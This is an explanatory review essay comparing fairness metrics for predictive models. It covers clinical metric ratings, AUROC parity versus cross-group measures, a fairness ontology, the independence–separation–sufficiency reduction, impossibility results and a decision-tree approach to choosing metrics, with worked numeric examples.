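Each of the three recommendations has a condition. Subgroup net benefit needs a clear clinical rationale. AUROC parity needs a calibration metric alongside it, because a model can rank patients correctly while giving them the wrong percentages. But the review rates all five calibration metrics "use with caution", so an auditor who follows this advice must use at least one metric that the review does not fully endorse.

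Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on some legitimate factor, such as their other illnesses. Matos and colleagues recommend it where that factor and the sensitive attribute are not expected to interact, and add that it fits European Union non-discrimination law. Deciding which factors are legitimate is difficult. If one group has had less access to doctors, its members will have fewer recorded illnesses, and comparing people with similar records would hide part of the inequality.

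Most of the 35 "inadvisable" ratings reflect a lack of testing, but some metrics have a known fault. In a disease that affects 1% of people, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate and may be more accurate than a sound model that flags everyone with a risk above 10%. Comparing accuracy between groups has the same weakness. Both of the individual fairness metrics are also rated inadvisable, so the scheme currently recommends no metric for checking whether similar patients receive similar predictions.

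Matos and colleagues call equalised odds inadvisable "despite being widely used", but they object to the word "odds" and to the combined figure mentioned in the first section, not to the condition itself. They allow an auditor to report the two gaps side by side, with caution, and if both are zero, the model satisfies equalised odds. A reader who uses one name for the combined figure and the condition would miss this distinction, which supports separating them.

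The review's classifications of the two AUROC metrics are harder to reconcile. It recommends the difference between two groups' AUROCs but calls their ratio inadvisable because it lacks clear motivation and validation. It does not explain why the ratio should need so much more validation than the difference.

The review's ratings are also in tension with its conclusion. Matos and colleagues argue that fairness should mean a minimum acceptable performance for every group, not equality above all else. They point out that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 have the same gap as 0.70 and 0.60 but may have very different consequences for patients. Yet most of the 63 metrics measure gaps. Worst-group recall, the lowest true positive rate of any group, comes closer to a minimum standard, but the review rates it "use with caution" because one small group with an extreme result can determine it.

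### One team, one field

The ratings are qualitative judgements, and the team did not test them with simulations or real data. João Matos carried out the search and extracted the data alone. Much of the framework comes from the team's earlier work. Chris Russell, one of the review's authors, helped draw the distinction between bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics. Two others, Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins, co-wrote the guidance on measuring performance that many of the ratings are based on.

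Experts naturally build on what they know, and the reasons given are clear enough for others to dispute. But a standard needs agreement from people who start from different assumptions, and no second team has yet rated the same list to see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

Excluding causal notions limits the scheme even within medicine. *What is Fair?* (2024), another review of fairness in health care, includes them and concludes that how to put fairness into practice in clinical settings "remains an open problem". The reasons for caution in the previous section still hold, and *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* adds that imagining a person with a different race may mean little, because their whole life might have been different.

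An auditor using the scheme still has to answer causal questions, even though it leaves out causal metrics. To decide whether past records are an acceptable reference and which factors are legitimate, the auditor has to ask why the groups' outcomes differ. The scheme depends on the answer but does not help the auditor find it.

### A challenge to AUROC parity

One of the three recommendations has met a technical objection. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that comparing AUROCs calculated within each group can miss unfairness between groups.

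Suppose a model scores four patients' risk of a heart attack. In group A, the patient who later has a heart attack scores 0.9 and the patient who does not scores 0.7. In group B, the corresponding scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group, so AUROC parity holds. But a hospital that treats everyone above 0.65 will treat the healthy patient in group A and leave the patient in group B who later has a heart attack untreated.

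An existing metric, the cross-group AUROC (xAUC), catches this by taking the patient with the heart attack from one group and the healthy patient from the other. It is 1 when the patient with the heart attack comes from group A, and 0 when that patient comes from group B. With k groups, however, there are k² such figures to read. Wang and colleagues propose a single figure for each group, m, which uses every pair with at least one member from that group:

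gAUC(m) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0, and Gᵢ = m or Gⱼ = m)

Here R is the risk score, i is a person who has the event and j is a person who does not.

They tested the idea on PREVENT, an equation for predicting heart disease and strokes caused by clogged arteries, using the records of 166,088 US patients. They also applied it to the concordance index, a measure related to the AUROC that accounts for when events happen. The index is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner received the higher score.

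| Patients | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group-level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| With public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| With private insurance | 0.787 | 0.816 | – | – |

The three racial groups look almost the same in the within-group figures but not in the group-level figures. Wang and colleagues are right on this point, and the four-patient example shows that the flaw is logical and not limited to one dataset.

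Their replacement is less convincing. Asian patients have the highest group-level concordance of the three racial groups but the lowest group-level AUROC. For publicly insured patients, moving from the within-group to the group-level figure makes the model look worse on concordance but much better on AUROC. Wang and colleagues call the second pattern "related but not identical", which understates the difference.

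The new figure also does not show who is harmed. In the four-patient example, the figure is 2/3 for both groups because both calculations include the same wrongly ordered pair. An auditor would see that the ranking had a problem but would find no gap between the groups.

The advice to pair AUROC parity with a calibration metric partly answers the objection. In the example, half of the patients in each group have a heart attack, but the average score is 0.80 in group A and 0.45 in group B, so a calibration check would show that the scores mean different things in the two groups. Matos and colleagues rated xAUC inadvisable pending further validation. Given the contradictory results from PREVENT, the same caution seems right for the group-level versions. But an auditor who reports AUROC parity without checking calibration could pass a seriously unfair model.

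### A dictionary that software can use

McGuinness and colleagues approach standardisation through the Fairness Metrics Ontology, which mainly records what each metric means and how it relates to the others, whereas Matos and colleagues recommend metrics. Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues (2022) presented the ontology's first version in *An Ontology for Fairness Metrics*. They wanted to help non-experts, who struggle to choose metrics and interpret the results when papers use different names for the same thing.

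Besides defining notions and metrics separately, the ontology links each metric to the notion it measures and lists alternative names.

| Notion | What the groups must share | Other recorded names |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate | Demographic parity, benchmarking |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | False negative error rate balance |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | False positive error rate balance, equal mis-opportunity |
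| Equalised odds | Both of these error rates | Disparate mistreatment, conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| Predictive parity | Precision | Outcome test, equal positive predictive value |

Even specialists mix up these names. In their preprint, Matos and colleagues described a study that compared false positive rates among intensive care patients, and they called its metric "predictive parity". They corrected the name to "predictive equality" in the journal version. With a shared list, an editor or a program could catch such a mistake.

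The ontology adds notes for names that have two meanings, because a list of synonyms does not help with these. According to one note, some authors use "group fairness" to mean only statistical parity. According to another, "individual fairness" may refer to a looser or a stricter condition.

The ontology can also support automatic inference. A user stores facts about a model as linked statements, such as "this model has a true positive rate of 0.80 in group A", and a program called a reasoner combines them with the definitions. For the hiring model in the first section, the reasoner could infer equal opportunity from the true positive rates and predictive equality from the false positive rates, and then equalised odds from those two results. The user does not need to know any of these terms beforehand.

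Real models rarely produce exactly equal rates. If the true positive rates for two groups were 0.80 and 0.79, the model would fail equal opportunity under a strict rule. The ontology therefore includes "thresholded" notions, which allow a margin. Someone still has to choose the margin and check whether the gap could be due to chance, and people often disagree about a model because they disagree about these steps.

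Franklin, Powers and colleagues (2023) extended the work to models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, in *An Ontology for Reasoning About Fairness in Regression and Machine Learning*. They found no earlier review of metrics for such models, and sorted the metrics they collected by the notion of fairness each one measures. Their web application builds queries for users who do not know the query language.

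Linking a metric to a notion is useful because the metric may test only part of that notion. For a predicted quantity, statistical parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group. Suppose a model predicts salaries of 40,000 and 60,000 dollars for two people in group A, and 50,000 dollars for both people in group B. The difference in averages is 0, even though the distributions differ. Another metric in the ontology, which measures the largest gap between a group's cumulative distribution and the overall one, gives 0.25 and so shows that the model does not satisfy statistical parity.

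The ontology also offers a way around the dispute over taxonomies, because it can classify a notion at once by the rate it relies on, by the kind of algorithm it suits, and by whether it works with any algorithm. Researchers could then agree on a common set of labels without agreeing on which matters most, which is a more modest and more realistic goal than a single classification.

The evidence that the ontology helps people is thin. Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues evaluated it by following how queries guided the choice of metrics for one model of synthetic data. This shows that the method can work, but not that non-experts choose better metrics with it. The published file also contains mistakes, such as defining an algorithm-specific notion as one that is not restricted to particular algorithms. Mistakes like this matter more in a standard than in a single paper, because software could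 copy them into every audit that relies on the standard.

### Several standards at once

Attempts to create one standard have added to the number of schemes. Matos and colleagues built a new taxonomy from earlier ones. The Fairness Metrics Ontology has at least three counterparts, including fairops' *fairness_ontology*, which is also meant to provide "a unified, machine-readable framework" for notions and metrics.

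*How fair are we?* (2024) describes a general model for building fairness metrics from parts. In that model, a metric includes a formula, the values that count as fair, and a tolerance. In the Fairness Metrics Ontology, the tolerance belongs to a notion rather than to the metric. If two auditors calculate the same gap in selection rates but allow different tolerances, they are using one metric under the ontology and two under *How fair are we?*.

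Mendez and Kampik describe a fairness problem in terms of people, resources and their attributes. On their scale 1 means fair, but when fairness is measured as a gap in selection rates, 0 means fair. Software that combined results from both measures without converting them would report fair models as unfair.

A precise common language makes it possible to prove how notions of fairness relate. Equality means that everyone receives the same amount, and strict equity means that everyone receives exactly what they need. Mendez and Kampik prove, for example, that any case of equality can be rewritten as a case of strict equity. They pick one person and define everyone's need as the amount that person received. Everyone then has exactly what they need if and only if everyone has received the same amount.

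The proof is correct, but the needs in it are invented to match the amounts people received. In Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which the paper also models, a family with a low income may need much more help than one with a high income. A formal language can establish that two conditions are equivalent under given definitions, but not that the number labelled "need" reflects what a family needs.

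## The case that most metrics reduce to a few criteria

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in *Classification* that researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing groups, but that there are "essentially three fundamentally different ones". If they are right, most of the proposed criteria are one of these three under another name, tested only in part, or measured on a different scale.

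### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Two things are statistically independent, written ⊥, when knowing one gives no information about the other. With D for the decision, Y for the true outcome and G for the group, as in the first section, the three criteria are:

- Independence: D ⊥ G
- Separation: D ⊥ G | Y
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ G | D

The table puts them into words and applies them to the hiring model from the first section.

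| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Hiring model (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The share of applicants selected | Fails: 0.50 and 0.32 |
| Separation | The share selected among qualified applicants, and the share selected among unqualified ones | Meets: 0.80 and 0.80, 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | The share qualified among selected applicants, and the share qualified among rejected ones | Fails: 0.80 and 0.50, 0.20 and 0.06 |

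The same conditions apply to a model's scores if the score S takes the place of D.

*A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) connects separation with the point of view of the people being judged, and sufficiency with that of the decision-maker. A qualified applicant wants to know how often the model rejects people like her, while a bank wants to know how many of the people it approves will repay. The bank can check sufficiency only for the people it approved, because it has no repayment records for those it refused.

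The list cannot easily shrink below three, because the criteria conflict. If a share p of a group is qualified, the group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under separation both rates are the same in each group, so the gap in selection rates is:

(TPR − FPR) × (p in group A − p in group B)

For the hiring model this is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.18, the gap found earlier. The gap disappears only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. *Classification* proves similar conflicts for the other two pairs. Independence and separation need not conflict when the outcome has more than two values.

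### Old conditions under new names

*Classification* ends with a dictionary of 19 named criteria. It marks eight as equivalent to one of the three and 11 as relaxations (weaker versions). The table lists the main entries.

| Criterion | Equivalent | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Statistical parity, "group fairness" | Conditional statistical parity |
| Separation | Equalised odds, disparate mistreatment, conditional procedure accuracy equality | Equal opportunity, predictive equality, balance for the positive class, balance for the negative class |
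| Sufficiency | Conditional use accuracy equality, calibration within groups | Predictive parity, Cleary model |

One "balance" condition requires qualified people to have the same average score in each group, and the other requires the same for unqualified people. The Cleary model, from the 1960s, requires that knowing someone's group does not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the score.

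The three names for equalised odds come from three teams working at about the same time. Hardt and colleagues chose "equalised odds" in 2016. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues arrived at the condition independently and called its violation "disparate mistreatment". The longest name comes from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a survey by Richard Berk and colleagues that is also the source of "conditional use accuracy equality". McGuinness and colleagues also record "test-fairness" and "matching conditional frequencies" as names for equal calibration.

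Some synonyms are used inconsistently. Castelnovo and colleagues note that "disparate mistreatment" sometimes covers every criterion that compares decisions with true outcomes, which would include predictive parity. The hiring model shows disparate mistreatment in this wide sense but not in the narrow one.

The conditions are older than these names. According to *Classification*, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass considered equal precision, now called predictive parity, in 1971. That same year, Richard Darlington tried to organise the subject with four criteria written as correlations, three of which correspond to independence or to relaxed forms of separation and sufficiency. In 1978, Mary Lewis reviewed equal precision and equal true and false positive rates for the US Federal Aviation Administration, nearly four decades before anyone called equal true and false positive rates equalised odds.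 This history is good evidence that much of what looks new in later research is older work under new names.

### How well the notions fit

A condition is a true relaxation of a criterion if every model that meets the criterion also meets the condition. Equal opportunity is a true relaxation of equalised odds because it is one of the two conditions that make up equalised odds. AUROC parity, which the dictionary omits, is another. If qualified people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, and unqualified people's scores do too, the two groups must have equal AUROCs.

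Conditional statistical parity is related to independence but is not a weaker form of it, because independence can hold when conditional statistical parity fails. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have a degree. An employer selects for interview 40 graduates from group A, and 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates from group B. Both selection rates are 0.40, so independence holds. But the employer selects half of the graduates in group A and all of the graduates in group B, so conditional statistical parity given degree status fails.

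Sufficiency is also a loose match for the notions grouped under it. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people who score 0.9 are qualified. Sufficiency can hold, because the score treats the groups alike, but the score is badly calibrated. *Classification* shows that relabelling the scores, here by changing 0.9 to 0.6, always repairs this, and so calls sufficiency and calibration "essentially equivalent". That is reasonable when they are used as conditions, but the difference matters more for metrics, because at this score a measure of the gap between groups would be 0 and a measure of calibration error would be 0.3.

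Sufficient scores can also lead to decisions that violate predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and an employer selects everyone above 0.5. In group A, 80 people score 0.9 and 20 score 0.6, and in group B the numbers are reversed. Precision is then 0.84 in group A and 0.66 in group B. Someone who reports that a model "satisfies sufficiency" therefore has to specify whether they mean the scores or the decisions.

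Even a true relaxation can give a different result from the full criterion. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) applied a list of definitions to one model of loan applications. The model satisfied predictive parity but failed conditional use accuracy equality, and it satisfied equal false negative rates but failed equalised odds. Grouping each pair under one heading is convenient but hides a difference that would matter to a borrower.

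### Redundancy by algebra

Some metrics are redundant whatever the data. The true positive rate and false negative rate add up to 1, so the gap between groups in one is the gap in the other with its sign reversed. The same holds for the other three pairs in the table, which shows each gap in the hiring model as group B minus group A.

| Rate | Gap | Its complement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0 | False negative rate | 0 |
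| False positive rate | 0 | True negative rate | 0 |
| Precision | −0.30 | False discovery rate (unqualified share of those selected) | +0.30 |
| Negative predictive value (unqualified share of those rejected) | +0.14 | False omission rate (qualified share of those rejected) | −0.14 |

An auditor can compare two groups on any of these eight base measures by taking a difference or a ratio. With several groups, the auditor can then report the largest gap between any two of them, the average over all pairs, or the largest gap between one group and the whole population. This one template therefore produces 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 "metrics".

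Algebra reduces the 24 difference metrics to 12, because complementary rates have the same differences apart from the sign. It removes none of the 24 ratio metrics, because complementary rates have different ratios. In the hiring model, the ratio of the lower to the higher negative predictive value is 0.85, which would pass a four-fifths test, but the ratio of the false omission rates for the same rejected applicants is 0.29, which would fail.

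The template therefore yields 36 distinct metrics. With only two groups, the largest gap and the average gap are equal, which leaves 24. But all 48 metrics measure departures from four conditions: equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal precision and equal negative predictive values. The first two make up separation, and the other two make up sufficiency. The 48 metrics do reduce to two criteria, but mostly because the reduction ignores how each metric measures a departure.

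### Three attempts at a general form

Castelnovo and colleagues connect several fairness conditions through a shared form, D ⊥ G | W, where W is whatever the decision-maker may legitimately take into account. If W is empty, the condition is statistical parity. If W is a credit rating, it is conditional statistical parity, and if W is the true outcome, it is equalised odds. If W contains every feature except the sensitive attribute, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical must have the same chance of a loan, which is close to Google's definition of counterfactual fairness.

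This scheme makes the value judgement in each condition explicit, because someone has to decide what belongs in W. But sufficiency does not fit the form, because it reverses the roles of the decision and the outcome.

In language processing, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, worked with metrics instead of conditions. They reviewed 146 papers, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and fitted 22 of them into three general forms:

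- A pairwise comparison averages the gaps between pairs of groups.
- A background comparison measures each group against a reference, such as all the test sentences.
- A multi-group comparison takes all the groups at once and reports, for example, the standard deviation or the range of their results.

The user supplies a base measure and a way of comparing its values. Each form also has a counterfactual version, which compares variants of the same sentence, such as "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". Two of the four metrics that don't fit the scheme would fit if the background and the group could have different base measures. This shows that the scheme is flexible, but it would explain less if it could be adjusted to fit almost any metric.

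Setting the metrics out in this way revealed duplicates, such as a "TPR difference" and a "recall difference" from different papers. Recall is another name for the true positive rate (TPR). It also revealed mistakes. Two influential metrics add up each group's distance from the overall error rate without dividing by the number of groups. If every group is 0.05 away, the result is 0.10 for two groups and 0.50 for ten. Another metric adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so an average gap of 0.04 becomes 0.18.

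Czarnowska and colleagues then tested the metrics on two models that classify the sentiment of a sentence and one that finds names in text. They filled sentence templates with terms for different groups and compared the results. The choice of base measure perhaps mattered most. For one sentiment model, a metric based on false negatives showed marked bias for sentences that mention cis people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth), while the matching metric based on false positives showed none. An auditor who used only the second metric would have missed the problem, even though the two have the same general form and differ only in their base measure.

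The third attempt changes how groups are compared. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, observe that many metrics calculate a value for each group and then take the largest gap between any two groups. They replace the largest gap with a measure of sparsity, which is high when a few values in a list make up most of its total. The approach covers statistical parity and equalised odds, and it works for any number of groups and for models that predict several classes or a quantity.

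Their main choice is the PQ index, which they take from work on shrinking neural networks. For the values w₁ to w_d of d groups, in the version they use for their main results, it is:

PQ = 1 − (w₁ + … + w_d) / √(d × (w₁² + … + w_d²))

PQ is 0 when all the groups have the same value. The fraction in this formula is the square root of Jain's index, the measure of even sharing described earlier, so PQ = 1 − √J. For the hiring model's selection rates, J is 0.95 and PQ is 0.02. PQ and Jain's index always rank models in the same order, so this unified metric is Jain's index, which dates from the 1980s, on a new scale.

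Sheng and colleagues also define a version of equalised odds for models that predict a quantity, as the gap between groups in a measure such as average squared error. They write that they know of no similar criterion, but the ontology by McGuinness and colleagues already contains an "error gap", the difference in expected loss between two groups. Average squared error is one kind of expected loss.

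For yes-or-no decisions, their version of equalised odds has a more serious fault. It averages each group's true and false positive rates before comparing the groups, so a gap in one rate can cancel an opposite gap in the other, as also happens in AI Fairness 360's average odds difference.

In tests with few groups, the sparsity metrics ranked methods for reducing bias much as the usual metrics did, but with many groups the rankings diverged. Suppose that two groups have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.10. The largest gap is 0.40 and PQ is 0.17. If eight more groups join at 0.50, the largest gap is still 0.40 but PQ falls to 0.03, even though the group at 0.10 is no better off. Sheng and colleagues value the stability of sparsity metrics because tiny groups can produce extreme gaps. They also warn that relying on sparsity may under-represent small or marginalised groups, as this example illustrates.

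### The same zero point, opposite rankings

Metrics for the same condition all have their ideal values when a model meets it exactly. Real models almost never do, and the metrics can then rank two models differently. The table compares a model that selects 2% of one group and 1% of another with a model that selects 60% and 50%. Every measure in the table has its ideal value only when the selection rates are equal.

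| Measure | Rates of 0.02 and 0.01 | Rates of 0.60 and 0.50 | Looks less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.10 | Second model |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0012 | 0.0073 | Second model |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.83 | First model |
| Gini index | 0.17 | 0.05 | First model |
| PQ index | 0.051 | 0.004 | First model |

Mutual information measures how much the decision reveals about a person's group. The figures assume groups of equal size. *Classification* also defines independence as zero mutual information. Sheng and colleagues offer the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, as an alternative to the PQ index.

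With typical tolerances, an auditor who accepts differences up to 0.05 would pass the first model and fail the second, while an auditor who applies the four-fifths rule would do the opposite.

The reason is a simple formula:

ratio = 1 − difference / higher rate

If the higher rate is the same in both models, a larger difference always means a lower ratio, so the two metrics rank the models in the same order. The rankings can differ when the overall selection rate changes, such as between a scholarship and a routine loan, or between a strict and a lenient threshold.

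Czarnowska and colleagues prefer differences to ratios. They argue that a ratio exaggerates small gaps between low rates and hides large gaps between high ones, a problem that medical researchers know from reports of health risks. In their tests, low rates inflated the ratio of false negative rates for female and male names. But a difference can also mislead, since 0.01 looks negligible even when the higher rate is only 0.02, twice the lower one.

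The difference and the ratio measure different things. If each group has 1,000 applicants, raising the lower rate to match the higher one would help 10 people in the first case and 100 in the second. Yet in the first case an applicant from the favoured group is twice as likely to succeed. Someone counting lost opportunities would look at the difference, while someone looking for signs that a process favours one group would have good reason to look at the ratio. Both measure independence, so reducing the notions to three still leaves the choice of metric open.

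### What the three criteria leave out

Some notions fit none of the three headings, even when they use the same table of errors. Treatment equality, another term from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. In the hiring model the ratio is 10/10 = 1 in group A and 4/16 = 0.25 in group B. The model meets separation but fails treatment equality, so treatment equality is not a relaxation of separation.

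Equal accuracy is also a distinct criterion. If a model has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups, separation holds. With the same applicants as before, its accuracy would be 0.80 in group A and 0.74 in group B, because group B has more unqualified applicants and the model is less accurate on them.

A third case is Robert Thorndike's 1971 criterion, which requires the number of people selected from each group to match the number who are qualified. The hiring model meets it in group A, with 50 selected and 50 qualified, but not in group B, with 32 selected and 20 qualified. *Classification* says in its notes that this criterion and sufficiency are "incomparable" in general. But the criterion is one of Darlington's four, and the dictionary lists it under Darlington's name as a relaxation of sufficiency.

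Defenders of the reduction have a good reply to these three cases. If independence and sufficiency both hold, group membership is unrelated to the decision and the outcome taken together, so every cell of the table of errors has the same share in each group. Separation, equal accuracy and treatment equality all follow. Berk and colleagues define "total fairness" as meeting all five conditions, while McGuinness and colleagues define it using only the three criteria, but the two definitions are equivalent. The reply has limited practical value, though, because total fairness is impossible when the groups contain different shares of qualified people.

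For decisions with two outcomes, auditors should publish three numbers for each group: the share of people who are qualified, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Together these describe the group's whole table of errors. For group B they are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.20, from which a reader can calculate the selection rate of 0.32, the precision of 0.50, the accuracy of 0.80 and the error ratio of 0.25. With the same three numbers for every group, the reader can work out any of the 48 metrics except comparisons with the whole population, which also need the groups' sizes. Czarnowska and colleagues also recommend reporting results for each group, because an average over many groups can conceal a problem that affects only one or two.

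Individual and causal notions are harder to reduce to a few criteria. Castelnovo and colleagues argue that group and individual fairness lie on a continuum. As W in their general form includes more features, the groups being compared become smaller and more alike, until the condition compares nearly identical people. They conclude that the dispute is about which features a decision may legitimately depend on, not about the metrics. This argument works for individual fairness if "similar" means having the same recorded features, but it does not help an auditor who thinks two people with different records are equally deserving.

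Causal notions of fairness do not reduce to these criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call their three criteria "observational" because anyone who knows how scores, decisions, outcomes and groups are distributed can check them without knowing how the pattern arose. Two employers could have the same table of errors even if one rejects people from group B out of prejudice and the other uses a relevant test for which worse schooling left group B less prepared. All three criteria, and every other metric calculated from the table, would give the two employers identical results.

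## The case for many metrics, chosen by setting

Even after the notions of fairness are reduced to a few criteria, people still have to choose which ones a model should meet. They cannot settle that with mathematics, as Narayanan argued in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), a tutorial that became a reference point for this view. People understand fairness differently, and each definition reflects some of their values. Narayanan therefore thought that the growing number of definitions was "to be celebrated, not shunned", and that searching for one true definition was a mistake. Adopting a single official metric makes an organisation's moral choice harder to see but does not remove it.

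### Twenty definitions and one credit model

In the same year, Verma and Rubin published their test of one credit model against 20 definitions. They used the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and gives each a good or bad credit rating. They compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women, because the data contain no single women. The model met six definitions, failed eight and partly met two, both of them forms of calibration. The other four were causal definitions, which Verma and Rubin only illustrated with a diagram. The table shows some of the results, with good credit as the positive outcome.

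| What must be equal | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Selection rate, given similar credit history, job, age and loan size | 0.46 | 0.49 | Holds |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | Holds |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fails |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.74 | Holds |
| Negative predictive value | 0.49 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 | Holds |

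Some of the failures favor men and others favor women. Men with bad credit were more likely than women with bad credit to get a good rating. But 51% of the men the model rated as bad risks were actually good risks, compared with 37% of the women.

Some of the disagreement comes from how large a gap is tolerated. Verma and Rubin judged by eye, treating gaps of 0.03 as minor but a gap of 0.06 in selection rates as a failure. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.93, which would easily pass a four-fifths test.

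One of the six passes, on "fairness through unawareness", also means little. This metric requires a model not to use the sensitive attribute. The original model did use sex, and changing an applicant's recorded sex altered the decision in 8.8% of cases. Verma and Rubin retrained the model without that input and repeated the test. No decisions changed, because the model no longer used the one value being altered. They concluded that no other input was a proxy for sex, but the test could not have detected a proxy because it left all the other inputs the same.

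### Why the criteria conflict

The hiring model from the first section had equal error rates in both groups and unequal precision. To see why, let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Qualified people whom the model selects make up pT of the group, and unqualified people whom it selects make up (1 − p)F, so:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

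With T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 in both groups:

- Group A, p = 0.5: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8
- Group B, p = 0.2: 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5

The same formula, written as odds, shows that this is no accident of the numbers:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × T / F

If T and F are the same in both groups, precision can be equal only if p is equal too, unless the model has no false positives. Its precision is then 1 in every group, though it may still miss qualified people. When base rates differ, only a model that makes no errors can combine full sufficiency with equal error rates.

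The employer could instead equalise precision. Raising it to 0.8 in group B without changing T would require cutting F there from 0.2 to 0.05. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

Chouldechova's 2017 version of the result solves the formula for F:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × T

A small difference in base rates explains most of the 0.15 gap in false positive rates that Verma and Rubin found between men and women. Their figures imply that about 69% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit. With a true positive rate of 0.86 and a precision of 0.73 for both sexes, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.71 for men and 0.59 for women, a gap of 0.12.

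Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a matching result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose that qualified people have the same average score, a, in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average score, b. If the score is also calibrated, each group's average score equals its share of qualified people:

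- Group A: 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5
- Group B: 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Any two different base rates give the same answer.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalise the problem to any finite checklist of criteria that each compare an average between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on the list and still fail one that isn't on it, even when base rates are equal. For example, two groups may have the same average score and the same share of people above 0.5, but different shares above 0.7. The theorem is good evidence that no checklist is complete, but weaker support for long checklists, because it treats every statistical difference as a possible unfairness, whether or not anyone has a moral reason to care about it. Smola and Smola also prove that the worst remaining difference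 shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria.

### How much room approximate fairness leaves

Auditors rarely demand exact equality. Bell, Bynum and Stoyanovich (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible fairness criteria once those criteria are relaxed slightly. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, take that paper's experiments on real datasets as a sign that the criteria often conflict less in practice than the impossibility theorems suggest.

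The amount of room depends on the base rates and the model's accuracy. Each row below describes a model with equal error rates in both groups.

| Base rates (A, B) | T and F | Precision (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.50, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.50, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.30 |

An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass the first model on both criteria. A small tolerance does not help much with the third criterion, because precision for group B would rise only to 0.59 even if the employer improved both of that group's error rates by 0.05.

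Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) report in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that an earlier attempt to satisfy calibration and equalised odds approximately made predictions much less accurate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the gaps for both statistical parity and equalised odds in every domain, since reporting only one metric could hide the trade-offs involved in improving it.

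Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on what they stand to gain. An authority can equalise the error rates and then offer the groups different rewards until they comply equally often, which makes precision equal too. But if compliance is generally more burdensome for one group, the authority has to set higher stakes for that group to make precision equal.

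### Choosing with a decision tree

Someone who accepts that several notions of fairness are legitimate still has to pick one for a given model. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) designed a decision tree for this choice, the Fairness Compass, in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. The table follows one path through the tree for a bank that approves loans automatically, where a positive outcome means the borrower repays.

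| Question | The bank's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law or policy require equal representation? | No | Statistical parity is not compulsory |
| Do base rates differ, and should the metric accept that? | Yes to both | Statistical parity drops out |
| Are the recorded outcomes reliable? | Yes, the bank sees who repays | Metrics that use true outcomes remain |
| Does precision or the true positive rate matter more? | The true positive rate, so that creditworthy people have equal chances | Separation |
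| Does the model give a score or a decision? | A decision | Compare error rates |
| Which errors matter most? | Refusing people who would repay | Equal opportunity |

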